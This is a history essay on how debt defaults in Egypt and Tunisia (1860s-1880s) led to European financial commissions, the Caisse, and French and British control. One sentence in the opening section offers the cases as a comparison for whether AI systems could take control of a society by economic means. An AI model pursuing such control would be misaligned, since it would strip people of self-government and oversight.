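# Sovereign debt and financial control in the occupation of Egypt and Tunisia

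## How Egypt and Tunisia came to owe more than they could pay

France occupied Tunisia in 1881 and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. Both countries were then self-governing provinces of the Ottoman Empire whose rulers had spent the previous two decades borrowing from investors in Paris and London. Both had defaulted, failing to pay interest or principal when it was due, and had then accepted commissions of Europeans with power over their revenues. Historians disagree about how the debts were related to the conquests. Some hold that debt was an instrument of conquest, others that strategy and rivalry among the European powers were decisive, and others that the commissions were a creditors' remedy that conquest displaced. The two cases also offer a historical comparison for the question of whether AI systems could gain control over a society by economic means before, or instead of, using force.

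The debts come first, since each of those views rests on some account of who ran them up and on what terms.

### Two Ottoman provinces and their lenders

The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and Tunisia in 1574 but never governed either closely. Tunçer (2021), in *Foreign Debt and Colonization in Egypt and Tunisia (1862–82)*, describes a loose bargain in which the sultan received tribute, soldiers and formal recognition, and local rulers did the governing. Egypt's ruler was the Khedive, whose family had held the office by hereditary right since the early 1840s. Tunisia's ruler, the Bey, had wider powers, including his own army, navy and coinage, and the freedom to declare war and sign treaties. The Khedive was also less free to borrow. Under an 1841 decree, Egyptian officials levied all taxes in the sultan's name, which implied that the Khedive needed the sultan's permission to raise a foreign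 loan.

Both dynasties spent heavily on European-style armies and administration, at first out of their own resources. Toussaint (2016), in *Francia se apoderó de Túnez usando la deuda como arma* ("France seized Tunisia using debt as a weapon"), finds no foreign loans under Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805, or under Ahmed Bey, who ruled Tunisia from 1837 to 1855. Toussaint campaigns for the cancellation of public debts and his account is accusatory, but he draws on a valuable source, the French finance inspector Victor Villet, who reported on the Tunisian loans in 1872–73. Ahmed Bey's programme had largely failed by the end of his reign. He had disbanded the standing army, and his largest palace was unfinished. After him, the state kept selling short-term treasury bills, called *teskérés*, to rich Tunisians and resident Europeans.

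Those Europeans were largely outside either ruler's authority. Under the capitulations, a set of old Ottoman grants, they answered to the law of their own consuls, who acted partly as judges. In Tunis the British and French consuls, Richard Wood and Léon Roches, pressed the Bey hard for reforms. In September 1857 he promised to protect the persons and property of subjects of every religion, and a constitution followed at the start of the 1860s. Foreigners gained the right to own land while remaining under their own law. An Anglo-Tunisian convention, which The London Gazette printed in November 1863, barred the Tunisian authorities from interfering in the inheritance when a British landowner died without a will.

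The loans took the form of bonds, which are tradable promises of payment. Suppose a state issues a bond with a face value of 100 francs at 7 per cent. It owes the holder 7 francs a year (the coupon) and 100 francs at the end of the term. If investors doubt that the state will pay, they will offer less than 100 francs for the bond. If they pay 80, the issue price is 80 per cent, and the coupon gives them a return of 8.75 per cent a year. If the bank that arranges the sale keeps a commission of 10 francs, the treasury receives only 70. The coupon then amounts to 10 per cent a year of what the treasury received, and at the end of the term the state must repay 30 francs more than it received.

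To sell such bonds, a government promised its lenders particular taxes or properties as security, known as pledged revenues. Many contracts also required a sinking fund, a yearly payment beyond the interest to gradually repay the principal. Governments also had floating debt, short-term bills that they could seldom pay off and had to renew constantly at whatever rate lenders asked at the time.

Lenders in Paris and London had money to invest. According to Toussaint, borrowers in the French market paid 4 to 6 per cent, while foreign loans could yield a real 10 or 11 per cent. London finance houses liked Egypt for its rich resources and the prospects of the Suez Canal. The arranging bank took its commission when the loan was issued, so much of its profit did not depend on whether the loan was later repaid. Dealers in Paris spoke of "turban securities", and banks paid newspapers to print reassuring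 articles about them.

### Tunisia, 1863 to 1867

Tunisia's floating debt doubled from about half a million pounds in 1861 to about a million a year later. Early in 1863 the Bey sought to borrow 25 million francs abroad to pay it off, and bankers from London and Paris made offers, each supported by a consul. Wood, the British consul, backed an offer from the Rothschilds to lend the full amount at 8 per cent. The Bey turned it down under French influence, and the contract went to Émile Erlanger, a Frankfurt banker whose bank was in Paris. Wood claimed that Erlanger had offered him 500,000 francs for his support.

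According to Tunçer, the loan had a face value of 35 million francs (£1.4 million), carried 7 per cent interest, was issued at 96 and ran for fifteen years, secured by revenue from the *majba*, a poll tax. Erlanger kept 14.5 per cent for subscription fees and other charges. The Bey received about 30 million francs and agreed to repay 65 million.

Thirty million in and 65 million out sounds like extortion, but the repayments stretched over fifteen years, and any long loan at a high rate produces a ratio of this kind. If the Bey paid in equal annual sums, each came to 65/15, or 4.33 million francs. The true annual cost is the rate *r* at which fifteen such payments are together worth 30 million on the day of the loan:

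30 = 4.33 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−15] / *r*

Borrowing in Paris cost the Bey about 11.7 per cent, while borrowing in Tunis cost around 12 per cent at the time. On price alone, he did no worse in Paris than he would have in Tunis.

These figures are less certain than they look. Toussaint counts 78,692 bonds of 500 francs, a face value of 39.3 million rather than 35 million. His number fits the repayment better, since equal payments at 7 per cent add up to just under 65 million on 39.3 million, but less than 58 million on 35 million. However, he also has Tunisia paying 1,025 francs on each bond, or more than 80 million in all, and the two totals cannot both be right. The sum Tunisia received depends on what one counts. Investors were to pay 480 francs a bond and Erlanger kept 65, which leaves 32.7 million francs for Tunisia. Another 2.7 million then went missing, which brings the total down to the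 30 million on which both accounts agree. Toussaint thinks the prime minister, Mustafa Khaznadar, and Erlanger are the most likely to have taken it. If one treats the missing money as theft rather than as a cost of the loan, the rate falls to about 10 per cent.

Toussaint calls the loan a true swindle. The interest rate does not support that charge, but there is better evidence in what people did with the bonds and the money. Erlanger reported selling the whole issue, about half of it in Paris and half in Tunis. Toussaint argues that more than 30,000 bonds went unsold, and that Erlanger kept them, charged commission on them as though he had sold them, and drew the interest. A Paris financial paper estimated in 1869 that residents of France had bought at most 5,000 bonds. Erlanger also claimed to have bought back nearly 21,000 bonds in January 1864, but the market price did not move, which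 is hard to explain if the purchases were genuine. This evidence is circumstantial, but it supports the charge much better than the 65 million does.

Villet also described how the old debt was repaid. Holders of *teskérés* collected their cash at the office of Erlanger's agent in Tunis, and a government broker sitting nearby took it back in exchange for new *teskérés*, issued at 91 per cent of face value. Villet called this a comedy and estimated that it increased the debt by about 15 million francs. He also found that the loan money delivered to the Bey's palace never entered the state's general accounts, and he saw no sign that any of it had paid for public expenses. The new loan, at 11.7 per cent, therefore added to the 12 per cent borrowing it was supposed to replace. Had it replaced that borrowing, it would have left the treasury roughly where it was.

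The Bey struggled to service the loan from the beginning, so he doubled the poll tax and extended it from the countryside to the whole country. On 10 March 1864 the French vice-consul at Sfax telegraphed that all the tribes had agreed to refuse the new rate of 72 piastres. The revolt spread from the tribes to the towns. Rebels accused Khaznadar of selling the country to the French and cited the Erlanger loan as proof. Britain, France and Italy sent warships to Tunisian ports. On 21 April the Bey gave up the increase, and the French consul, who was mediating between the two sides, persuaded him to abolish the constitution as well.

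The Bey then repressed the revolt with Ottoman help and made the rebel districts pay for it. A vice-consul named Espina calculated that the government took 23 million piastres from the Sahel, the coastal region, between October 1864 and January 1865, and that its officials extorted some 5 million more for themselves. French officials reported floggings, confiscations and torture. The levies gave the treasury far more than an ordinary year's revenue, but debt payments and new purchases soon used up the money. The revolt and its punishment had also damaged the economy that had to fund all later interest payments.

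In March 1865 the Bey borrowed from Erlanger again. Tunçer puts the face value of this second loan at 25.9 million francs and calls its conditions similar to those of the first. Toussaint puts it at 36.8 million, on much worse conditions. Investors now paid 380 francs for a 500-franc bond, and after commissions of 18 per cent and some 3 million francs of diversions, Tunisia received less than 20 million. On Toussaint's figures, assuming interest was paid every year and the principal at the end, the loan's cost to Tunisia works out at nearly 15 per cent a year, well above the old local rate. The word "swindle" is easier to justify for this loan than for the first. Villet also found that Erlanger had agreed to supply a hundred new rifled cannon for a million francs but had delivered old guns with disguised breeches, which had cost him perhaps a fifth of that.

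Investors then became reluctant to lend to distant governments, because Mexico had defeated a French expeditionary force and repudiated bonds that Erlanger and others had sold in Paris. In February 1867 Erlanger tried to place 200,000 more Tunisian bonds but sold only 11,033. Other bankers asked for 15 per cent. The harvest failed that year, and by contemporary reports famine and cholera killed some 20,000 people. Tunisia's debt had reached £6.7 million, and a year's payments on it came to about £1 million, more than the government's entire tax revenue. The two Erlanger loans account for at most £3 million of the debt, so more than half must have come from elsewhere, presumably largely from short-term paper. In August 1867 the Bey missed the interest payment on his bonds, and their price in Paris collapsed.

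### Egypt, 1858 to 1876

Egypt took longer to reach the same point, mainly because it had more to pledge. In 1858 the ruler, Said Pasha, needed money for the Suez Canal. He avoided the sultan's veto by issuing treasury bonds, which were not formally a foreign loan. *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (Lutsky 1969), a Marxist history, puts the resulting floating debt at more than £6 million by the time Said died. In 1860 Said borrowed 28 million francs from a French bank on his personal account. The first proper state loan, £3.3 million, came in 1862 with the sultan's consent.

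His successor Ismail, Khedive from 1863, borrowed much more. Between 1862 and 1867 the government issued five further loans, totalling £18 million, against the revenues of whole provinces of the Nile Delta and, in some cases, against the *Daira*, the private estates of the ruling family. The 1868 loan, for £11.9 million, barred Egypt from issuing another for five years. In 1870 Ismail borrowed against his private estates, and in 1872 the government issued a state loan with a new bank and the sultan's support. The 1873 loan, for £32 million, was the largest in the country's history, and its security included the railways of Lower Egypt, the salt tax, and the personal and indirect taxes. Almost all the state's general revenue was now pledged to this loan and earlier ones.

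An article from the late 1870s in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which The Victorian Web reproduces, shows fairly clearly how much of this money reached Egypt. The table lists the article's figures for three Egyptian loans alongside Toussaint's for the two Tunisian ones.

| Loan | Face value | Cash received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia 1863 | 39.3m francs | about 30m francs | 76% |
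| Tunisia 1865 | 36.8m francs | under 20m francs | 54% |
| Egypt 1868 | £11.9m | £7.2m | 60% |
| Khedive's estates 1870 | £7.1m | £5.0m | 70% |
| Egypt 1873 | £32.0m | £20.1m | 63% |

The 1873 figure slightly understates what Egypt got, because the lenders paid part of the loan in Egypt's own treasury bonds. Interest and sinking fund on the 1868 loan came to 8 per cent of the face value, which was more than 13 per cent of the cash Egypt received. Tunçer gives that loan an effective interest rate of 8.86 per cent, which is presumably closer to what the bond buyers earned. In December 1875 the British government sent Stephen Cave, a member of Parliament, to Cairo to examine the accounts. He concluded that no Egyptian loan had cost less than 12 per cent a year, including the sinking fund, and that an 1866 railway loan had cost 26.9 per cent.

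Ismail also borrowed, in effect, from his own landowners. Under the *Mukabala* of 1871, a landowner who paid six years' land tax in advance was permanently exempt from half the tax. According to the Britannica article on The Victorian Web, which compares the bargain to suicide, the government would raise about £27 million and lose some £2.5 million a year from 1885. The comparison is a little unfair, because the annual charge of about 9 per cent was cheaper than anything Ismail could get in London. But the loss was permanent and reduced the land tax, which supplied nearly half of all revenue. Because the advance payments were entered in the accounts as ordinary income, Egypt also looked more solvent in the mid-1870s than it was.

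A financial crisis in 1873 left little spare capital in the markets, and after the Ottoman government's partial default in October 1875 nobody would lend to Egypt on ordinary terms. In November Ismail sold his shares in the Suez Canal, 45 per cent of the total, to the British government for around £4 million, which the Rothschilds advanced. The sale left Egypt with an annual charge. A statement of its spending for 1876 includes £198,000 of interest on the canal shares, about 5 per cent of the price.

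The legal position of his creditors had changed in the same months. In September 1875, by agreement with the powers, Egypt introduced the mixed courts, in which European judges sat alongside Egyptian ones. Foreigners could now sue the government, the administration and the estates of the Khedive's family whenever an administrative act infringed an established private right, so the courts could hear claims over the Khedive's loans. Until then, an unpaid foreigner had depended largely on what his consul could obtain for him. As Tunçer points out, the courts put the claims of every European nation on an equal footing, which was at times inconvenient for Britain in Egypt, as a comparable system was for France in Tunisia.

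Cave's report appeared on 3 April 1876. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons on 31 March that Ismail himself had asked the British government to release it. Ismail may have hoped that it would restore his credit, but the market fell at once. The Spectator, a London weekly, went through the figures that week. Revenue was £10.8 million, including *Mukabala* payments. The tribute to the sultan, the administration, the canal-share interest and the service of the long-term debt took £8.75 million, and smaller charges reduced the surplus to £1.8 million. But Egypt also had a floating debt of at least £18.2 million, which cost about 24 per cent a year, or about £4.4 million. This left an annual shortfall of £2.6 million, which Ismail could cover only by issuing more bills at the same rate.

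In the spring of 1876 Egypt could still pay its bondholders, but not the holders of its short-term debt, many of them French firms. In April Ismail suspended payment on the short-term treasury bonds. Cave had put the total debt at £75 million, excluding £5 million of loans that were nearly paid off. The Egyptian government's decree in May gave £91 million. According to Hansard, Cave told the Commons that part of the difference was the cost of converting the old debts into a new one.

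### Explaining the debts

Contemporaries tended to explain the debts first by dishonesty, and for Tunisia it is hard not to. Khaznadar took a commission on every loan and transaction for more than thirty years, and if Villet was right about the accounts, the Tunisian public got nothing from the 1863 loan. Egypt is a more mixed case. In an August 1876 debate reported in Hansard, Cave blamed officials who plundered the treasury while in office, and foreign advisers who urged schemes on the Khedive and were often the contractors who would build them or the financiers who would fund them. He had seen sugar factories left unfinished, with expensive machinery lying about. But when another member complained that Ismail had little to show for the money except an army and a war in Abyssinia, Cave pointed to a navigable irrigation canal 160 miles long.

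The Britannica went further in the Khedive's defence. It calculated that of the £45 million Ismail had received, more than £30 million had gone back to the lenders in interest and other charges and £10 million to the Suez Canal Company, as an indemnity under an award by Napoleon III, so he could have squandered only £4 million. This is too generous to Ismail because it leaves out the floating debt and the taxes, which were bringing in some £10 million a year by 1876. Paying interest out of loans left more tax money to spend on palaces. Still, the £30 million indicates how much of the later borrowing went to service earlier debt. The figures also show that the canal, though a large cost and the one that started Egypt borrowing, was a modest part of the £91 million.

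The fall in cotton prices may also help to explain why Egypt's revenue fell behind Ismail's plans. Egyptian growers earned exceptional prices while the American Civil War kept the southern crop off the market, and lost them after the peace of 1865. The dates do not match especially well, however, since Egypt took its two biggest loans in 1868 and 1873, and The Spectator still described its trade in 1876 as immensely larger than before, though no longer growing. Tunisia had no cotton boom, yet it defaulted first. A broader argument about trade and tax revenues is more plausible. *The tale of three public debt crises* (Nabli, 2023) compares the two countries with the Ottoman Empire between 1860 and 1884 and gives these revenues a major part in how severe each crisis became.

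On the three Egyptian loans in the table, face value exceeded the cash received by nearly £19 million, about a fifth of the debt of 1876. Part of that gap was the ordinary price of risk, and investors can hardly have overrated the risk by much, since their payments stopped in 1876. Risk does less to justify the bankers' commissions, because the bankers collected them whatever happened afterwards. The interest rate also mattered more than the amount borrowed. The Spectator thought that Egypt could easily have carried £72 million at 4 per cent, the rate at which a great power borrowed. Because lenders feared a default, Egypt paid three times that rate on its bonds and six times that rate on its bills, and those payments did much to cause the default.

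Short-term bills seem to have ruined Egypt's finances, and they weighed heavily on Tunisia's too. Both rulers could issue them quickly and quietly, in Egypt even without the sultan's permission, and both kept issuing them after long-term loans gave them a chance to stop. The Bey reissued his *teskérés* while Erlanger's agent was still redeeming the old ones. Ismail raised £32 million in 1873 and owed more than £18 million on short-term paper less than three years later. The Spectator doubted that any loan would help unless somebody could prevent the next one. It thought that only a government, or a body of capitalists strong enough to take control of the Egyptian treasury, could still save Ismail from bankruptcy. Tunisia's creditors had already had such control for several years.

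## Tunisia: from the financial commission to the French protectorate, 1867 to 1884

When the Bey missed his interest payment in August 1867, his creditors were already divided into two rival groups. One group had bought the Erlanger loans and looked to the French government for help. The other had lent to the Bey in Tunis itself. *Debt and Imperialism in Pre-Protectorate Tunisia, 1867-1870* (Sabatini and Conte, 2018) describes these local lenders as mainly Italian and British protégés, people protected by those countries' consuls. During 1867 they got hold of much of the security that the Bey had promised to the Paris bondholders.

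*La Conquête de la Tunisie*, by the French diplomat Paul d'Estournelles de Constant, explains how France took control of Tunisia. He went to Tunis in 1882 to help set up the protectorate. Before the book came out in 1891, he showed the proofs to the foreign ministry and to Jules Ferry, who had been prime minister during the invasion. His account of French motives is therefore partisan, but he is precise about decrees and sums.

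Khaznadar, still the Bey's prime minister, invited local creditors to exchange their assorted paper for a single type of bond that paid 12 per cent. He held four of these conversions between March 1867 and January 1868. The French consul persuaded French merchants to stay out of the first, but they joined the later ones to avoid being the only ones left with the old paper. Khaznadar also issued more bonds than the conversions needed and sold the rest for 18, 16 or even 4 francs for every 100 that the state promised to repay. As security he offered the poll tax and the customs, which already secured the Paris loans. The buyers took over the collection of these revenues themselves and formed a local commission to manage it, while the Paris bondholders went unpaid.

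D'Estournelles de Constant suspects that Khaznadar and the British and Italian consuls, Wood and Pinna, plotted to build up enough British and Italian claims to give Britain and Italy a part in any settlement. He concedes that the local creditors, who had an obvious motive, may have thought of the scheme themselves. Either way, two sets of creditors now had a claim on the same taxes, with three governments behind them.

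### From a French plan to a three-power commission

The French consul, de Botmiliau, nearly obtained sole control for France. On 4 April 1868 the Bey approved a commission that would collect all of Tunisia's revenues and divide them between the creditors and the state. It was to have eight members: a French finance inspector, two delegates of the Paris bondholders, a representative of the French residents, two Tunisians and two nominees of the foreign merchants. Frenchmen would probably have held half the seats, and the Bey needed the French consul's agreement on which two Tunisians to appoint.

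Britain and Italy refused to recognise the decree because they objected to French control of the commission, though not to a commission as such. Tunçer cites The Times, which expected a commission to make the collection and use of revenue more regular and so improve the chance of payment. The Bey then went back on the decree, claiming he had signed under intimidation, and on 24 April de Botmiliau lowered his flag and broke off relations.

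France was preoccupied with Prussia, and it gave way rather than threaten the Bey with force and risk a quarrel with both Britain and Italy. On 6 May the foreign minister, de Moustier, denied any wish to shut out other countries' subjects and invited the two powers to help amend the plan. In return they were to stop encouraging the Bey to resist. On 30 May Khaznadar brought de Botmiliau the Bey's ratification of the April decree, on the understanding that the three powers would rewrite it. They took another year to agree on the seats. On 5 July 1869 the Bey signed the decree that created the international financial commission.

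This sequence explains why historians give conflicting dates. Tunçer writes that the Bey consented to a nine-member international commission in April 1868, but the plan he approved that month was the French one. The commission that ran Tunisia's debt dates from July 1869, so the British Foreign Office's confidential collection of letters, *Establishment of a Commission for regulating the finances*, covers both 1868 and 1869. *Debt Economy and Class Transformation in Tunisia* (Caligiuri, Conte and Sabatini, 2024) dates the start of compulsory financial administration to 1870, the year of the settlement with the creditors.

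### Who could collect, spend and borrow

The commission had nine members in two committees. The three-member executive committee managed the finances. Its president was Khayr al-Din, a Tunisian general of Turkish origin who spoke French, had carried out missions in Paris and by now openly opposed Khaznadar. The other two members were a Tunisian minister and Victor Villet, the French inspector who later reported on the Erlanger loans. The Bey could no longer borrow, issue treasury bills, grant concessions or enter into any other commitment without this committee's consent.

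The control committee represented the creditors. Holders of the local debt elected two Italians and two Anglo-Maltese (British subjects from Malta), and holders of the Paris loans sent two Frenchmen. The six members checked the executive committee's operations and could veto them. According to d'Estournelles de Constant, French holders of the local debt outnumbered all the others combined but had no seat. This seems inconsistent with Sabatini and Conte's description of the local creditors, and as a French official, he had reason to exaggerate.

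The control committee soon wanted more than a veto. Its members argued that the commission existed for the creditors' benefit and that the executive committee should carry out their instructions. The two sides eventually compromised by giving the creditors their own tax administration, run by a council of five. The executive committee appointed one member, a Tunisian delegate, and the whole commission chose the other four to represent the creditors: one French, one British, one Italian and one European of any nationality. The council collected the pledged revenues, either with its own staff or by leasing collection rights to private contractors, and reported to the executive committee every quarter.

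The Bey's government went on collecting all the other taxes and paid its expenses from them, under the executive committee's supervision. Tunisians had two of the three votes on that committee, so the Bey had not formally handed his treasury to foreigners. But the creditors' delegates could block the committee's decisions, and the most reliable taxes no longer passed through the treasury.

### The settlement of 1870

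Villet first had to find out how much the government owed. He called on everyone with a claim, including suppliers, officials, workmen and servants, to submit their papers by a deadline or lose their rights. These claims came to 55 million francs. There were also 40 million francs of conversion bonds and 66 million outstanding on the loans of 1863 and 1865, not counting unpaid interest. The total was just over 160 million francs, with annual interest of 19.5 million.

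Tunçer puts the December 1869 estimate much lower, at 121.6 million francs. The Paris loans and Villet's miscellaneous claims add up to 121 million, so the lower estimate may have left out the conversion bonds, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. The diplomats of the three powers also disagreed about the total.

The commission first proposed cutting the debt of 121.6 million francs to 56 million, a reduction of 54 per cent, with interest payments that would gradually fall. Local bankers and Tunisian bondholders opposed this and demanded guarantees. The arrangement reached on 23 March 1870 was much more favourable to them. It created a unified debt of 125 million francs at 5 per cent, which was a little over a fifth less than a debt of 160 million but slightly more than the 121.6 million. The main relief came from lower annual interest payments, which fell by two-thirds, from 19.5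 million francs to 6.25 million.

Creditors exchanged their old securities for new bonds with a face value of 500 francs, and nobody received any money. The new bonds paid 25 francs a year and sold for about 130 francs on the market. D'Estournelles de Constant lists the terms of the exchange.

| Old claim | New bonds |
|---|---|
| Loans of 1863 and 1865 | 1 for each old bond |
| First conversion | 6 for 5 old bonds |
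| Second conversion | 9 for 10 |
| Third conversion | 2 for 5 |
| Fourth conversion | 51 for 60 |
| Other floating debt | 1 for every 500, 715, 1,250 or 2,500 francs claimed, depending on the category |

The Paris bondholders kept all their capital, but their interest was cut by two-sevenths from the 35 francs a year that the old bonds had paid. The largest cuts fell on the floating debt. Many of these claims were invented, and creditors in the worst category lost 80 per cent. The terms for the fourth conversion look surprisingly generous, given that it included most of the bonds Khaznadar had sold for a few francs per hundred.

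In exchange for accepting less, the creditors took twenty-six sources of revenue, among them the customs, market dues, stamp duty, the tobacco monopoly, the levy on olive trees and the land tax of several provinces. They chose the ones that were easiest to collect. These taxes were supposed to yield 6.5 million francs a year, enough for the interest and 250,000 francs of administrative costs. The commission estimated Tunisia's whole revenue at 13 million, which left the government with:

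13.0 − 6.5 = 6.5 million francs a year

D'Estournelles de Constant thought the 13 million too high, although he also gives the government's share as 7 million. The government had to use this to support the Bey and a great many princes, pay ministers and officials, and maintain roads, ports and public buildings. The taxes it still had were also the hardest to collect. They were mainly the poll tax, now 45 piastres a head, and payments in kind from the provinces and the nomads, which it often had to send armed expeditions to collect.

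The rules for good and bad years were more damaging than the equal split. If the pledged taxes brought in less than 6.5 million francs, the government had to make up the difference from its own share. If they brought in more, the surplus went to paying off the principal. If a bad harvest reduced both halves by a fifth, to 5.2 million each, the government would owe the creditors 1.3 million and have 3.9 million left. A 20 per cent fall in revenue would therefore cut its income by 40 per cent. In a good year, when both halves rose by a fifth, it would keep only the increase in its own taxes. Several harvests had just failed in Tunisia, and these rules protected the creditors from most of the risk of another poor one.

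D'Estournelles de Constant compares the arrangement to the tale of a mare that would have got used to going without food if she had not died of hunger. The comparison is fair to the rules, but the settlement was still a great improvement on 1867, when the year's debt payments exceeded the government's entire tax revenue. Lutsky, who regarded the commission as the instrument of foreign usurers, puts the new interest charge at half of state spending.

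### Recovery under Khayr al-Din

The commission did not begin operating under the settlement until March 1872. The two committees quarrelled, and so did the consuls. De Botmiliau clashed with his countryman Villet because his job as consul was to protect the privileges of French residents, and Villet had come to end such privileges. Before France went to war with Prussia in 1870, de Botmiliau had written that the commission was a last attempt to save the country, and that if it failed France might have to occupy Tunisia.

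France's defeat in that war left the commission vulnerable to pressure from its other members. In January 1871 the Italian consul used a private claim for damages to demand that Italian property be exempt from tax and inviolable. The commission protested that this would prevent it from doing its work, since it could collect nothing on any Italian estate. Wood supported the commission against his Italian colleague. According to Lutsky, the Italian government prepared a naval expedition but dropped the plan when Britain, France and the Ottoman government jointly objected. Later that year, after Khayr al-Din had gone abroad on the Bey's behalf, the sultan issued a decree that recognised the Bey's hereditary rule and his freedom in domestic affairs but reaffirmed Ottoman rights over the province.

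Khayr al-Din replaced Khaznadar as prime minister in 1873. He wanted European-style reforms but feared French domination, and he had long favoured closer ties with the sultan as protection against it. In office he nevertheless worked well with the French consul. Tunçer reports that Khayr al-Din's reforms raised the government's revenue for the first time since 1870 and that the creditors received their payments on time. In January 1876 the Tunis correspondent of The Times wrote that "we pay our coupons regularly" and recommended the Tunisian system for Egypt. The newspaper said the system succeeded because the government could not raise new loans without the commission's approval and because taxes were set aside to pay the creditors' interest.

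Both reasons are sound, but the commission had had its veto since 1869 and revenue did not recover until the government changed. Khaznadar, the chief minister, took a cut of every loan and so gained by evading the commission. Khayr al-Din, who replaced him, had presided over the commission's executive committee and wanted its rules to work. British investors also helped by putting money into railways and other companies and founding the London Bank of Tunis in August 1873. By 1876 most of these ventures had gone bankrupt or passed into French hands.

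Khayr al-Din lost office in 1877 to conservative opponents at court. Tunçer records no second default between then and the invasion, so Tunisia seems to have still been paying its bondholders when France invaded. But its finances were weak. In 1883 the consolidated debt was still 125 million francs, the same as in 1870, so the surplus meant to pay off the principal can seldom have appeared. A new floating debt of 17 million francs had also built up. Some of this may date from the fighting of 1881 and the two years after it. But if most of it was older, the Bey's government had found ways to borrow despite the commission.

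### The invasion and the two treaties

At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, Britain and Germany let France know that they would not oppose it in Tunisia. France did not act until the spring of 1881, after tribesmen had raided across the Algerian border. The French blamed the raids on the Kroumirs, who lived in the forested mountains of the north-west and over whom the Bey had little authority. During a revolt in 1867 they had sheltered the Bey's brother. Lutsky says that the French provoked the incident but offers no evidence. The raids seem to have been real, though the expedition that followed was far larger than a police operation against hill tribes would need.

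About 30,000 French troops crossed the border. Lutsky dates the crossing to 12 April, but most accounts, including the modern edition of d'Estournelles de Constant, give 24 April. Another 8,000 landed at the port of Bizerta a few days later and marched on the capital. On 12 May they surrounded the Bey's palace at Bardo, just outside Tunis, and he signed the treaty they had brought.

In the Treaty of Bardo, the Bey accepted a French occupation to restore order on the border and the coast. France took charge of his foreign relations, promised to protect him and his dynasty, and agreed to carry out Tunisia's existing agreements with the European powers. A French minister-resident would supervise these arrangements, though the treaty did not use the word "protectorate". France also gained the right to reorganise Tunisia's finances to secure payment of the debt and protect the creditors' rights.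 This clause offered reassurance to bondholders of every country, and the financial commission remained in place for the time being.

Only the Ottoman and Italian governments protested. The Ottomans argued that the Bey was one of the sultan's officials and had no power to sign international treaties. Resistance inside Tunisia was much more serious. Soon after the treaty, a religious brotherhood led a revolt. The French captured the port of Sfax on 15 July after bombarding it for ten days, occupied Kairouan in October, and did not control the whole country until the end of November.

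The Bey had given up control of foreign policy in 1881 but still governed at home, at least in name. On 8 June 1883 his successor signed a second agreement, the La Marsa Convention, which used the word "protectorate" and bound him to carry out whatever administrative, judicial and financial reforms the French government considered useful. It also fixed the amount of the debt, and France undertook to satisfy the creditors. The Bey promised not to borrow again without French approval. He kept his throne and, according to Lutsky, an allowance of 1.25 million francs a year for his family, court and government.

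### The French guarantee and the end of the commission

The French guarantee removed the reason for having a commission. The creditors had taken over the customs and the other pledged taxes in 1870 because they did not trust the Bey to pay them. Under the guarantee, the French treasury would have to pay if Tunisia did not, which was far better security than the first claim on the tobacco monopoly of Tunis. The guarantee covered British and Italian creditors as well as French ones, so the British and Italian governments could no longer argue that they needed delegates in Tunis to make sure France treated all creditors equally.

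Tunçer explains that France made its guarantee conditional on putting the main government departments, beginning with finance, under French specialists who answered to the resident-general, as the head of the French administration was now called. France also had to persuade the other powers to give up their consular courts. Britain closed its court in 1884, and Italy agreed to suspend its rights under the capitulations. The commission ended on 2 October 1884, and a new Ministry of Finance took over its work. France now had the sole control of Tunisia's finances that it had sought in April 1868.

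The ministry reduced tariffs and the poll tax, improved tax collection, supervised spending and reformed the currency. It also converted the debt three times, in 1884, 1889 and 1892. These conversions had little in common with Khaznadar's. In a normal conversion, a government that can now borrow more cheaply sells new bonds at a lower interest rate to pay off the old ones, or lets holders choose between the new bonds and their money back. Tunisia could borrow more cheaply because lenders were now relying on French credit.

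Suppose investors would pay full price for guaranteed bonds at 4 per cent. The government could then refinance the whole 142 million francs, floating debt included, for 5.7 million a year, less than the 6.25 million it had been paying on the consolidated debt alone. Or it could keep paying 6.25 million a year and borrow 156 million, leaving the treasury 14 million after it paid off every old creditor. Tunçer finds that the actual conversions both brought new funds into the treasury and reduced the debt and the interest on it.

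The bondholders gained as well. Anyone who had bought one of the new bonds at 130 francs in the early 1870s and kept it now had a claim to 500 francs, guaranteed by the French state. In 1881, critics of the expedition were already accusing speculators of buying Tunisian bonds in the hope of such a profit.

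## Egypt: from the debt commission to the British occupation, 1876 to 1882

In October 1875 Ismail asked the British government for two financial experts, but it sent Stephen Cave to examine his accounts instead. Bay (2024), in *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol* ("Bankruptcy and Financial Control in Egypt"), follows the exchange through British diplomatic papers. Ismail had wanted employees who would serve under his own finance minister and whose presence would reassure lenders. When Cave asked to see all the financial records, Ismail realised that he could hardly refuse the same request from another government, and he feared this would lead to an international commission over his finances. But the bankers would not lend until they had read Cave's report, so he handed over the records. France and Italy then pressed to send missions of their own, and by May 1876 Egypt's finances were under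 an international commission.

### The Caisse

The first plan was a national bank under three European commissioners. According to *Modern Egypt* (Cromer 1908), France and Italy each agreed to choose one, but Lord Derby, the British foreign secretary, refused to interfere in Egypt's internal affairs. Cromer took part in much of what he describes. He joined the debt commission in 1877, as Evelyn Baring, and effectively governed Egypt after the conquest. His long quotations from official letters make the book very useful, but he had a strong motive to make the European officials look humane and Ismail look hopeless.

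Ismail stopped paying his treasury bills on 8 April 1876. A decree of 2 May revived the plan in another form by creating the Caisse de la Dette Publique, or public debt fund. France, Austria and Italy each chose a commissioner, but Britain again declined to choose one.

The Caisse received the pledged revenues, including the taxes of several provinces and of Cairo and Alexandria, the customs, and the salt and tobacco taxes. Local officials went on collecting them but had to pay the money straight to the Caisse instead of the treasury, whereas in Tunisia the creditors' delegates ran the collection of such taxes. Ismail also promised not to change Egypt's pledged taxes or take out a new loan without the commissioners' consent. In November each commissioner gained the power to sue the government in the mixed courts on his own initiative, and the Caisse's term was set to last until Egypt had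 redeemed the whole debt.

Ismail soon tested the first of these powers by ordering the customs director at Suez to pay the port's revenue to the palace. The director refused, because only a commissioner's signature made a receipt valid, and the government sent him to a remote part of the Sudan. The commissioners noticed that customs revenue at Suez had fallen for no obvious reason and that the port had a new director. They demanded to see the old one, and after several months of angry letters he appeared at their office. Cromer believed that he would never have come back if the Caisse had not taken up his case. The commissioners could enforce their rights, but only after they noticed that money was missing.

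Bay calls the Caisse stillborn because its founders went ahead without Britain, which had large interests in Egypt and on the route to India. The description fits the debt settlement that came with the Caisse, which lasted only six months, but the Caisse itself survived both Ismail and the British invasion.

### Goschen, Joubert and the Dual Control

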